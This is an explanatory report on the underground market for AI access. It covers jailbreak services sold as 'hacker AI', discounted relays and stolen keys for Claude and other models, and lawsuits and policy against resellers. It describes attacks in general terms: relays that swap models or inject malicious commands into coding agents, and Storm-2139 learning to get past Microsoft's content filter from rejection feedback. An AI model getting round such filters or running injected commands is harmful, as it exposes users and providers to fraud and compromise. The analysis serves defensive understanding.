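Security companies can also give a service publicity that its seller could not afford. Xanthorox first appeared on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and then on darknet forums in February 2025, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. News outlets around the world reported on it. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* calls one of its promotional videos an advertising stunt and says that alarming descriptions on security companies' blogs added to its mystique. The article adds that nobody had shown Xanthorox to be a new generation of criminal AI.

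### Inside one service

The clearest view of the business comes from the leaked source code of one jailbreak service. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St. Petersburg reported on the code in December 2026 without naming the service. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) summarizes their findings.

The sellers advertised an AI for hackers that they claimed could scan a target's computers for open ports, which are possible ways in, and write polymorphic viruses, which keep changing their own code to escape detection. Neither function existed. The product was an open-weight Mistral model that drew its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. The operator used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers don't see, to instruct it to act as an AI without restrictions.

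More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid, a conversion rate of about 5% or slightly less. Some of the accounts may belong to security researchers or to people who signed up twice, so the share of potential customers who paid could be higher.

Positive Technologies and ITMO found that sellers of such services charge between $60 and $700. That range describes the market and not this one service, but if the service's prices fell within it, each of the 200 customers paid once and nobody got a refund, revenue would be roughly between $12,000 (200 × $60) and $140,000 (200 × $700). The top figure is unlikely because every customer would have had to choose the most expensive option. If 180 paid $60 and 20 paid $700, the total would be $24,800.

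*Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (CNews, 2026) gives a different price for ordinary subscriptions, $20 to $50 a month. At those prices, 200 customers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month until some left, as dissatisfied customers probably would. At either price, the service looks like a small business that earned tens of thousands of dollars, much as WormGPT did in 2023. Those earnings might still be a good return for one or two people, because the model itself was free.

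The leak concerns a single service, and a service whose operators failed to protect their own code may be worse than its competitors in other ways too. But the finding fits the pattern from 2023, when the *Malla* team paid for services that did not arrive or barely worked. In both cases, a buyer had no good way to check the seller's claims before paying. Buyers of illegal tools also can't complain to a court or a card company, which makes them attractive targets for fraud.

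### The dispute over importance

Several security companies say the trade is growing. Kaspersky says in its forecast for 2027 that active sales of AI tools on the darknet began in 2026, according to CNews's *Распространение вредоносных ИИ-инструментов и трансформация методов хактивистов* (2026). Help Net Security's *DIG AI*, on an "uncensored" assistant of that name, reports that mentions and use of malicious AI tools on criminal forums rose by more than 200% in 2024–2025. Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems told The Record that the dark web has hundreds of uncensored models.

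*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. The title names two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", AI agents that anyone can buy ready-made do most of the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI to help with their coding but run their businesses much as before. To find out which was closer to the truth, the researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms related to AI. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025.

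Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. One also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The team chose some of the 3,200 threads at random, some by topic and some with a language model. The model's picks overrepresented people who use AI to write code, and the model put almost every thread it picked in the wrong category. The team therefore relied on its own reading rather than the model's categories. That makes the study's conclusions more trustworthy, though they depend on two people's interpretation of the posts.

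Hughes and colleagues, who call jailbreak services "Dark AI", found plenty of curiosity about them but no significant evidence of users saying they had learned to hack or made working tools with them. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or posted chats in which the bot had discussed something forbidden, usually in general terms. Others complained that the code didn't work without a lot of expert help. The researchers suggest that newcomers talk about these chatbots partly to feel that they belong to a hacker community.

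The sellers of one well-known service seem to have agreed. In a 2024 post, they complained about how the media portrayed it and described it as nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. They said anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak.

Interest in Dark AI fell after early 2024, and forum users talked more about jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024, users complained that working jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually lasted only days or a week before the provider blocked them. Some went back to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the downloaded copy, but they found those models slower and less capable. The researchers take this as evidence that safeguards on closed models hold back unskilled criminals, even though a determined person can get around them.

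Experienced criminals had less reason to buy a jailbreak service. Most of the programming in a criminal business is ordinary work, such as building a website or sorting emails, and a mainstream model will help with it because the request looks harmless. For the parts specific to crime, forum users mostly rely on scripts that others have already written and tested. A chatbot that writes unreliable malware is a poor substitute for a proven tool sold on the same forum.

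The study covers only forums that anyone can join, which is an important limitation because it misses invitation-only groups, private conversations and the more professional gangs. Someone who found a profitable use for a jailbreak service might also keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that on these forums, a technique that works usually leads to a trade in guides and add-ons, and they found no such trade around Dark AI. This argument is reasonable for techniques that many people can use, but weaker for techniques used by a small group with a good reason to keep them secret.

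The reported growth of over 200% is hard to reconcile with the decline that Hughes and colleagues found, since the periods overlap. The two findings may be based on counts of different things. A count of mentions can include news stories, advertisements and discussions of jailbreaking ChatGPT, and advertisements can increase without any rise in the number of satisfied customers. The trade may also have moved to Telegram, where at least two of the newer WormGPTs operated. It is hard to judge the size of the trade from a percentage rise without the underlying numbers. In the forum study, WormGPT never featured in more than 25 threads at a time.

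Some of the strongest evidence that the threat is exaggerated comes from security companies, even though they have a commercial interest in making criminals sound dangerous. Positive Technologies, ThreatDown and Cato all found ordinary models behind the criminal branding. *Dark AI*, from the Russian security company BI.ZONE, concludes that most of the advanced attack tools on forums are based on open-source security-testing software and that they cannot make up for a lack of skill. Even Sophos, which warned about Luciferus, has written that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI for deception.

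More recent evidence also points to the shift toward mainstream models, but it suggests that AI has become more useful to skilled attackers. Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 10, 2026, and found that forum users took up Claude for coding on a large scale from January onward. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes records of what attackers typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, all ordinary commercial products. The security team Cisco Talos collected these records from the attackers' own machines. The records cover only people who used the mainstream tools, so they can't show how many other criminals prefer jailbreak services.

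Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) describes a more serious case from May 2026, when the company found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents, through a commercial coding assistant, to write malware and test it against three leading security products. The agents produced about 80 modules and more than 70 ways to avoid detection, and cut weeks of manual work to days. The attacker then used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

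This case weakens the study's broader claim that AI has done little to change the technical side of cybercrime, because AI made a real attack faster. It is only one case, though, and the attacker may be one of the professionals the forums don't capture. It also isn't evidence that jailbreak services are more important, since the attacker didn't need one. Such services probably matter most to beginners, who are least able to tell a working product from a fake.

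Scammers are also following demand. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams on the forums, and most of them offered cheap access to Claude.

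## Resold and stolen access to closed models

Scammers use cheap Claude access as bait because many people already buy it. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks get a combined 3.6 million visits a month, though not every visit leads to a sale and one customer may visit every day. Relays have affiliate programs and price-comparison sites, and one directory of relays runs a daily lottery for API keys, with a cryptographic proof that the draw was fair. This trade looks far bigger than the one in jailbreak services, where the service with the leaked code had about 200 paying customers.

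### One request through a relay

Suppose a programmer in Hangzhou uses a coding assistant that reaches Claude through a relay, and she asks it to fix a bug. The relay checks the key it issued to her, sends the request through one of the Claude accounts in its pool, and deducts the price from her prepaid balance. Anthropic charges the account the relay used.

Several people earn money from resold access. A customer may buy it on the shopping site Taobao from a reseller, who buys in bulk from a relay and charges more. The relay sends customers' requests through a pool of accounts, and its operator earns the gap between what customers pay and what the accounts cost. The operator has to spread requests across the pool and replace accounts before Anthropic closes them. The accounts come from merchants who register or buy them in large numbers. Those merchants pay other suppliers for foreign phone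 numbers, payment cards and sometimes a way past identity checks. These expenses make each account more expensive, which limits how low the price of access can go.

Almost nobody runs the whole chain, according to Qian, which is why a new relay can replace a banned one so quickly.

Qian gives a typical price of 1 yuan, or roughly 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. The security company SOCRadar found one GitHub project that advertises a dollar of credit for 0.2 yuan, about three cents, and another that offers 500 requests to Claude Sonnet for 29 yuan. Most deals happen outside GitHub, where sellers list on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and provide customer support in chat groups.

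### Where the discount comes from

A relay that bought tokens at the official price and resold them for a tenth of that price would soon go broke, so someone else must be covering the difference.

| Source of the discount | Who bears the cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits and trials | AI provider or cloud company | Documented; some sellers advertise it |
| Split subscriptions | AI provider | Documented; operators describe doing it |
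| Stolen cards and reversed payments | Cardholder, bank or provider | Reported; share of supply unknown |
| Stolen keys and accounts | The account's owner | Thefts documented; share that reaches relays unknown |
| A cheaper model sold under another's name | Customer | Strong signs at some relays, but no proof of which model ran |
| Inflated token counts | Customer | Extra tokens billed at one relay; cause unknown |
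| Sale of customers' logs | Customer | Alleged |

Free credits are the easiest source to document because one seller, Poison Claude, explains them on its website. Poison Claude is the main case in Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. (Okta sells login and identity software, including tools against fake sign-ups.) Amazon's cloud service gives new customers $100 in credit, which they can spend on Claude, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Poison Claude says it pools accounts that have these credits and charges customers 5 to 15% of the official price. At 10%, a $100 credit brings in about $10, so the business works only while an account costs less than that to obtain. Okta thinks the accounts probably come from fake registrations.

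Poison Claude takes payment in cryptocurrency. Its operators accidentally exposed a page showing 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta reported the service to Cloudflare, which helps websites load quickly and hides their true location. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but, as of July 16, 2026, had declined to act against a second address the service used.

Startups can get much larger credits, up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. Ecomagent, a similar service with fewer than 1,000 users, claims startup credits pay for its discounts. A sample response in its documentation has a label that points to Google's cloud, but Okta found no such label when it tested the service, so the claim is unconfirmed.

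Creating accounts in bulk involves many failed attempts. Okta logged over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service's free trial, from only 251 internet addresses. Okta's report dates them between June 2023 and July 2026, but Kirk (2026), who works at Okta, says in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that they took place within one month of this year. One of the two dates must be wrong. The total works out to about 100 attempts a day over three years or about 3,500 a day over a month.

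Some people tap free chatbots directly instead of going through accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 513 open-source projects that turn free access to a chatbot into an API. One case it cites turns the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding assistant. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 forbid at least one of the practices involved. About 93% of the projects were created in 2026, though this may exaggerate the growth because older projects may have disappeared from GitHub before the count. The figures also don't show how much of this access is sold, since many of the projects may serve only their creators.

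Relays can also exploit flat-price subscriptions. A heavy user of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan can get far more usage than $200 would buy at per-token prices. A relay can divide one plan among several customers and give each an hourly quota. Qian also lists reselling unused quota and corporate or educational discounts.

Other methods border on fraud or are fraudulent. Lenhard describes sellers who buy credit, use it up and then ask the bank to reverse the payment, and others who pay with stolen cards.

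The most disputed source of revenue is the sale of logs. An operator can read and keep everything that passes through the relay. Records of coding sessions would make good training data for another model because they contain practical problems, the steps Claude took and solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers say that cheap access only serves to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs. Qian reports their claims but calls systematic harvesting and sale unverified. The closest thing to direct evidence is a handful of Hugging Face datasets that contain Claude's outputs and have no clear source, but an ordinary subscriber could have produced those. Okta repeats the allegation but cites Qian's article, so it adds no independent evidence.

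Qian also argues that resellers could charge 5 or 10% of the official rate only if they also made money from logs. Poison Claude weakens this argument, because free credits could also make prices that low possible. The White House memo of April 2026 on distillation doesn't settle the matter either, because it accuses Chinese entities of querying American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which they could do without buying anyone's logs.

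### Which model answers

A customer who orders Claude Opus through a relay can't see which model replied. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, each being one model sold by one relay, with a fingerprint test that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the relays.

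All 24 endpoints belonged to three services, which the team chose for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Some accounts, including Qian's, wrongly say that the team audited all 17 of the services it had identified. The 14 it didn't audit may be better or worse. A failed fingerprint test also doesn't prove that a service swapped the model, though it is stronger evidence when the answers match a specific cheaper model, as some did.

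Model swaps are a particular problem for researchers who study AI safety through a relay. At the services that Zhang and colleagues tested, scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official model's score to nearly double it. A paper could therefore report that a jailbreak works on one model when the relay had sent the prompt to another.

Cheap relays may be worse than expensive ones, but the evidence is weak. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the team picked 25 questions that the official version answered reliably and cheaper models tended to miss, and asked each one five times. The answers differed significantly from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others.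 If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), above the usual 5% cutoff.

The worst relay got 41% of its Opus answers right, compared with 100% for the official model, while another fell short by less than six percentage points. When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six relays failed again, three that had failed now passed, and two failed for the first time. One of those two charged the official price. It had matched Astra in the first round but fell 25 points short in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded, so it may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

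Wu and colleagues don't claim to know which model answered, because hidden instructions or different settings can also lower a score. A relay can also pass the test while substituting a cheaper model. When the team simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its Astra questions to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, the test detected it only 4% of the time. The sample also leaves out much of the Chinese market, because every relay added after the first batch had to have an English interface and accept credit cards or PayPal.

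### How a discount disappears

A relay also counts the tokens it bills for. For one short question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays in the same study each reported more than 4,400. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. These relays may add long hidden instructions to every request or alter the count. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged for exactly the tokens they reported. Only one of the six was among the five that reported thousands of extra tokens, so Wu and colleagues confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens only at that relay.

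Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, so a job that takes 10 million tokens costs $100. A relay charges $3 per million, a 70% discount, but bills the job as 30 million tokens. The customer pays $90 and saves only 10%. If the relay billed a little over 33 million tokens, she would save nothing. If it billed 30 million but also ran the job on a model that officially costs $2 per million, she would pay $90 for work she could have bought openly for $20.

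How close a customer comes to this depends on how she uses the relay. A surplus of 4,200 tokens triples the input of a request with 2,100 tokens but adds only about 4% to one with 100,000. Most of the surplus was also cached text, which the provider has recently processed and charges less to process again. Customers can also pay more without any dishonesty by the relay. Qian notes that a relay that keeps switching accounts loses the caching discount, so its customers pay full price for text that would otherwise be nearly free.

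### Tampering and leaks

Coding assistants run commands on the programmer's computer, so a relay that alters the model's answers can make them run malicious commands. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers, their word for services that forward requests to several providers, in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and independent online shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding assistant through each router in an isolated environment and let it carry out every instruction that came back, according to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

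Nine of the routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. One of them behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only when the assistant was working without human approval on projects in certain programming languages. Seventeen routers used login details for Amazon's cloud that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses, but their test would have missed attacks like these because they sent single, harmless requests without passwords and never ran the code. About 2% of the routers that Liu and colleagues tested inserted code, which is a low rate for someone asking a few questions but a high one for a company whose programmers give their AI assistants access to its servers.

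Even an honest relay can leak information between customers. Providers save recently processed text separately for each account, but a relay's customers often share an account and its saved text. One customer can sometimes find out whether another has sent a particular long document, because the provider reports that it has seen the text before. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that none of five open-source relay programs kept customers' saved text separate by default. Of the 28 models the team tested on OpenRouter, an authorized reseller, 12 had the same weakness. The leak is usually limited because the snooper must already have the text to check for it, though on one route the team recovered a short stretch of planted text that it had not been given.

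### Stolen keys and accounts

Many thefts of AI keys and accounts begin with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, keys and session tokens from a computer. A session token is a string that keeps a user logged in, so anyone who copies a valid one can often enter the account without a password or a second login step.

Criminals collect so much of this data that they give some away as advertising. In a second report, Okta examined a free batch that appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The batch contained 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. It also contained 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired.

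Okta's statement that it found AI-related session tokens on most of the machines is true only if it counts general Google logins, which open Gmail as well as Gemini and were on 4,144 machines. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7%. Okta also found 2,937 tokens in the different format that OpenAI uses, most of them from OpenAI, but didn't say how many machines they came from. Even some unexpired tokens won't work, because the owner's company may have cancelled them or may block logins from unfamiliar places. Still, this was one small free sample, and sellers presumably charge for the better material.

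Thieves can also get access without infostealers, because programmers often leave API keys in plain text in their settings files. Lenhard adds that if a company's support chatbot has no strict limits, a relay can send its customers' requests through the chatbot and leave the company to pay.

A stolen account may stop working as soon as its owner notices, so sellers compete on service. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes round-the-clock support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. Google's John Hultquist similarly described free replacements and discounts of up to 97%. Gizmodo also names Poison Claude as one of these marketplaces, but Okta says it runs on bonus credits.

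Buyers can't rely much on criminals' guarantees. One seller offered Okta's researchers an account at the AI video service for $40 in cryptocurrency and said it was better than a hacked one because no owner would try to recover it. The seller also falsely claimed that the account would become a paid membership when the free trial ended. A well-known cybercrime forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers.

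### What victims pay

Okta cites three recent losses. A software architect received a $25,000 bill in April 2026, an AI testing organization lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key, and another organization was billed nearly $1 million. These cases drew attention because the sums were large, so they are poor evidence of what a typical victim loses. Liu and colleagues give a better idea of how quickly strangers use up a stolen key. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost the owner $1,000.

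Spending limits would contain the damage from stolen keys. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers cap the use of a key, according to Okta. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Lenhard's investigation, wants stricter caps that cut off a key once it reaches a set dollar amount. Such a cap would also shut down a legitimate product that suddenly became popular, which may be why some companies leave their keys uncapped.

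Thieves with a company's cloud login can also rent graphics processors in its name and use them to run any open-weight model, including an uncensored one. This doesn't require access to anyone's Claude or GPT account. The company pays for the processors, and only it or its cloud provider could notice.

Stolen access also hides the person using it. Kirk points out that if someone plans a cyberattack through a hijacked account, the trail leads investigators to the account's owner. Relays can hide their users too. SOCRadar notes that Mandiant, Google's security firm, has linked one popular relay program to a hacking group it tracks.

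### The two trades compared

| | Resold access | Stolen access |
|---|---|---|
| Main victim | The AI provider or cloud company that funds the credits and flat-rate plans; the customer too, if the relay cheats | The owner of the account, who receives the bill |
| Typical buyers | Programmers, students and researchers in unsupported regions, and people looking for a discount | People looking for a discount, and criminals who want to hide |
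| Legality | Breaks the provider's terms and sometimes local licensing rules; criminal if the accounts come from fraud | Criminal for the thief and usually for the seller; a buyer who knows of the theft may also be liable |
| How a source of supply usually ends | The credit runs out or the provider closes the account | The owner or provider cancels the key or session |

Poison Claude does not fit clearly in either column. If it opens accounts under false names to collect Amazon's credits, it is probably committing fraud, although no individual customer loses money. Storm-2139, the network Microsoft sued, belongs in the right-hand column because it sold access using keys stolen from other customers.

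The victims also have different means of defense. Amazon could hurt Poison Claude by giving new customers less credit, though this would attract fewer honest customers too. A cap on his key would have limited the loss of the architect with the $25,000 bill. Neither measure would help against the other kind of abuse. Providers also have a stronger financial reason to stop the abuse of free credits, because nobody pays for the computing time, whereas they may still collect the money for a stolen key's use from its owner.

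## Lawsuits, arrests and government action against AI resellers

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, accusing them of abusing its AI service with keys stolen from its customers. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. The court papers describe the business in detail and give some idea of what a lawsuit can achieve against similar businesses.

### The case against Storm-2139

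The network used the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to generate images that its rules forbid. The keys belonged to several companies, some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company did not know exactly how the network had obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published the same day, however, traces the credentials to public sources. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave keys in code they publish.

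Microsoft sorts the network's members into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the tools, including a program that let customers describe a picture on a simple page and get it without writing code. A relay sent the requests to Microsoft under stolen keys and saved the finished images. The software also showed when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which Microsoft believes helped the network learn how to get past it. Providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. The network generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Three of the users don't appear to have broken Microsoft's content rules, so some customers may just have wanted cheap access.

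The amended complaint of February 27, 2025 names Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that all four supplied the network's infrastructure. The company had also traced other members to Austria, Illinois and Florida but did not name them.

The complaint makes seven claims. One is computer intrusion, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Two are for bypassing technical locks on copyrighted software and supplying tools to do so. Microsoft also claims trademark infringement, because hidden data in the images listed Microsoft as their source, and racketeering, based on repeated fraud. The last two claims, under Virginia law, are for interfering with Microsoft's computers and with its customers' contracts. The copyright law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation.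 Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 violations under each of the two copyright claims, so each could be worth $500,000 to $6.25 million, though it would be difficult to collect that from someone in Iran.

More practically, the judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered central to the scheme, Law360 reported in January 2025. According to teiss, the site was Aitism. Its address ended in ".net", and the company that manages all such addresses is in Virginia. Microsoft cited this as one reason the court had power over people who lived abroad. Sellers can hide their names and locations more easily than they can avoid the few companies that run the internet's address system, but they can register new addresses elsewhere.

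The lawsuit frightened some members. They speculated in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One anonymous email from a rival described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but such a tip is poor evidence of the number. Microsoft presents the reaction as proof of a strong deterrent effect. The reaction shows that people were worried, and it gave Microsoft new leads, but it doesn't show how many members stopped.

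Before it went to court, Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and it states that their abuse would otherwise have continued past September 2024. Yet it also alleges that the scheme went on until at least January 2025, so cancelling those keys cut off one supply without ending the operation. Microsoft expected the defendants to start again if they got more keys.

How the case ended is unclear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, mentions no judgment, arrest or sentence in the Virginia case, and Law360's summary of it shows no outcome either. Microsoft's list does give outcomes for some other cases, including arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 over a phishing service, and prison terms of two to three years that an Egyptian court imposed in February 2026 on a group that sold phishing kits. A criminal investigation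 may still be under way, because in early 2025 Microsoft was preparing referrals to police in several countries and had dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible prosecution.

The trade in stolen access continued anyway. In August 2026, a year and a half after the seizure, Okta found working keys for four AI services in a batch of stolen data that criminals were giving away. Without a count of stolen keys in use before and after the lawsuit, it is impossible to say whether the trade would have grown faster if Microsoft had done nothing.

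### Action against account sellers

Relays also depend on merchants who open accounts in bulk. Microsoft sued a similar business, Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam that sold about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts, along with tools for getting past sign-up checks. Microsoft reports that seizing the group's infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by around 60%. The Storm-2139 case has no comparable measurement. However, the 60% figure comes from the plaintiff, and there is no indication of how long the drop lasted.

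The people behind such businesses may never appear in court. In what seems to be the same case, Microsoft sought a permanent injunction against three people and a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants don't respond (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*). An injunction like this can help a company go after a seller's websites even if the seller ignores it.

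internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a closer parallel to a relay's supply chain. Microsoft accused two people of creating more than 580 fraudulent business accounts to obtain certificates that mark software as trustworthy. They allegedly sold the certificates to criminals, who used them to disguise malware. The court granted an injunction and ordered the company that had registered the site's address to block access to it. No AI model was involved, but a merchant who opens hundreds of Claude accounts under false names and sells them is doing something similar. An American AI company could try many of the same claims.

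Unlike the Storm-2139 complaint, that case included a claim for breach of contract, probably because the certificate sellers had opened their own accounts and accepted Microsoft's terms. Storm-2139 broke in through other people's accounts.

Chinese authorities have used criminal law against AI resellers. In Shanghai, they detained the relay operator, and the man who harvested credits through millions of accounts received a suspended sentence. His sentence is a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who resells a few subscriptions.

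### China's position

A relay that serves the Chinese public without filing can break Chinese law whether or not Anthropic objects. Qian compares relays to VPN services, which are also technically forbidden.

Qian found little enforcement in spring 2026, but the Shanghai detention and the Ministry of State Security's warning may be early signs of a broader crackdown. Alternatively, the authorities may only want to restrain the largest and most careless operators.

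China has little reason to enforce an American company's ban on Chinese customers. Its concerns are unlicensed services and where users' data goes. An operator who filed with the regulator and protected that data might satisfy Beijing while still violating Anthropic's terms. This limits how far the US and Chinese governments would cooperate, even if both wanted fewer relays.

### The American focus on distillation

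American policy has focused on distillation, and it treats relays mainly as a way for Chinese AI companies to reach American models. On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo on distillation to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* identifies it as NSTM-4. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. China denied the accusation, according to AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026).

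In the memo, the government promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. A memo to agencies can't create a new crime, so relay operators' legal position didn't change.

Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reports. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread these networks as tools built for a few AI companies, when a much larger public market uses the same kind of infrastructure.

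The disagreement affects what a crackdown would achieve. Closing public relays would hinder distillation if AI companies buy access from the same relays as everyone else, though most of the people affected would be ordinary programmers. It would do little to stop companies that have private networks. Anthropic's totals of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without distilling anything. Volume per account is therefore a weak sign of distillation, and a provider has to look for coordination between accounts and similarities in their questions.

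In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (CyberScoop, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Members of Congress have also proposed several bills. One from October would have the government's standards institute advise companies on defending against distillation attacks (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Another would let AI developers share more information about such attacks (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). Neither bill targets the relay trade, though shared information could help one provider spot accounts that another has closed.

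The bill that matters most to relays is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on April 15. Its category for account sellers, "fraudulent account network provider", covers any foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to people in China, Russia or certain other countries when a model's owner bars those people because of their location. This applies even if the accounts aren't stolen or opened under a false name and the customers aren't distilling anything. The bill exempts companies that only disguise users' locations so the users can speak freely online, which would protect many VPN services.

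The bill's penalties would apply to fewer parties than its definition covers. The president could freeze the American assets of an account seller based in one of the listed countries or controlled from there. Officials would also have to consider adding sellers who had helped with distillation to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies on it. The bill's public list of offenders would name those who carried out or directed distillation, but not relays that only sold accounts.

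Freezing assets would have little effect on an operator who keeps his money in WeChat and owns nothing in the United States. It could have more effect on the American firms that relays depend on. Cloudflare declined to act against one of Poison Claude's addresses when Okta complained, but it would have to stop serving any relay whose property the government had blocked.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it passes, officials will have 180 days to identify offenders and 210 to decide on the Entity List. IAPS points out that the government could already consider the Entity List and a 2022 law on the theft of intellectual property, so part of the delay is by choice.

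### Which laws fit which conduct

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), another think tank, thinks existing American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop state-linked distillation on a large scale. But it wants the House bill changed to avoid discouraging legitimate research. For the rest of the trade, how well the law covers a seller's conduct depends mostly on how the seller got access.

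| Conduct | Laws that fit best | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen key or account | Computer intrusion, fraud | Finding the people and reaching them abroad |
| Opening accounts with false details or stolen cards | Fraud, breach of contract | Linking many accounts to one person |
| Bypassing access checks or filters | Computer intrusion, anti-circumvention law | Proving what the seller's software does |
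| Selling to buyers whom a government has barred | Export control, sanctions | Applies only if an official rule covers the model or the buyer |
| Distilling a closed model | Breach of contract, possibly trade-secret law | Proving what the buyer did with the answers |
| Reselling honestly bought access | Breach of contract, Chinese licensing rules | Small provable losses and a seller abroad |

The last row is the hardest case. Suppose a man in Singapore opens a Claude account in his own name, pays the list price with his own card, and sells access at a markup to a programmer in Hangzhou. Nobody has lost a key or received a fraudulent bill. Microsoft's intrusion claim against Storm-2139 depended on the defendants having no permission to use the accounts, but this man is using his own account. The US Supreme Court also narrowed the intrusion law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling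 that a police officer who took money to search a database had not broken that law, because he was allowed to use the database.

Fraud doesn't fit well either. Anthropic might argue that he deceived it by accepting terms he meant to break, but it would have to prove his intention at the time, and it received full payment.

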